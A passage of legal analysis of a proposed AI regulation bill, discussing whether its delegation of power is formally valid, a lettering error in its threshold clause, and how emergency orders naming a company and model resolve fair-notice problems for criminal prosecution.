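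The delegation must also be formally correct. In the late 1980s, appeals courts threw out convictions over the drug MDMA because the Attorney General had not formally delegated the new power to list drugs temporarily to the DEA. The July FRONTIER text contains a drafting error that a defense lawyer could use. Its clause on raising the thresholds refers to definitions by letter, but the bill numbers them. A court would very likely overlook the mistake in a dispute over paperwork, and the sponsors can easily correct it.

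An emergency order avoids most of the fair-notice problem. Under the July text, it must name the company and the model, describe the acts that create the risk, and state what would lift the restriction. Once the company receives the order, its executives can't plausibly say they didn't know the model was covered, and a prosecutor would only have to prove that they carried on. The general definition still affects when the Secretary may issue an order, but the company can contest that in court before anyone faces prison.
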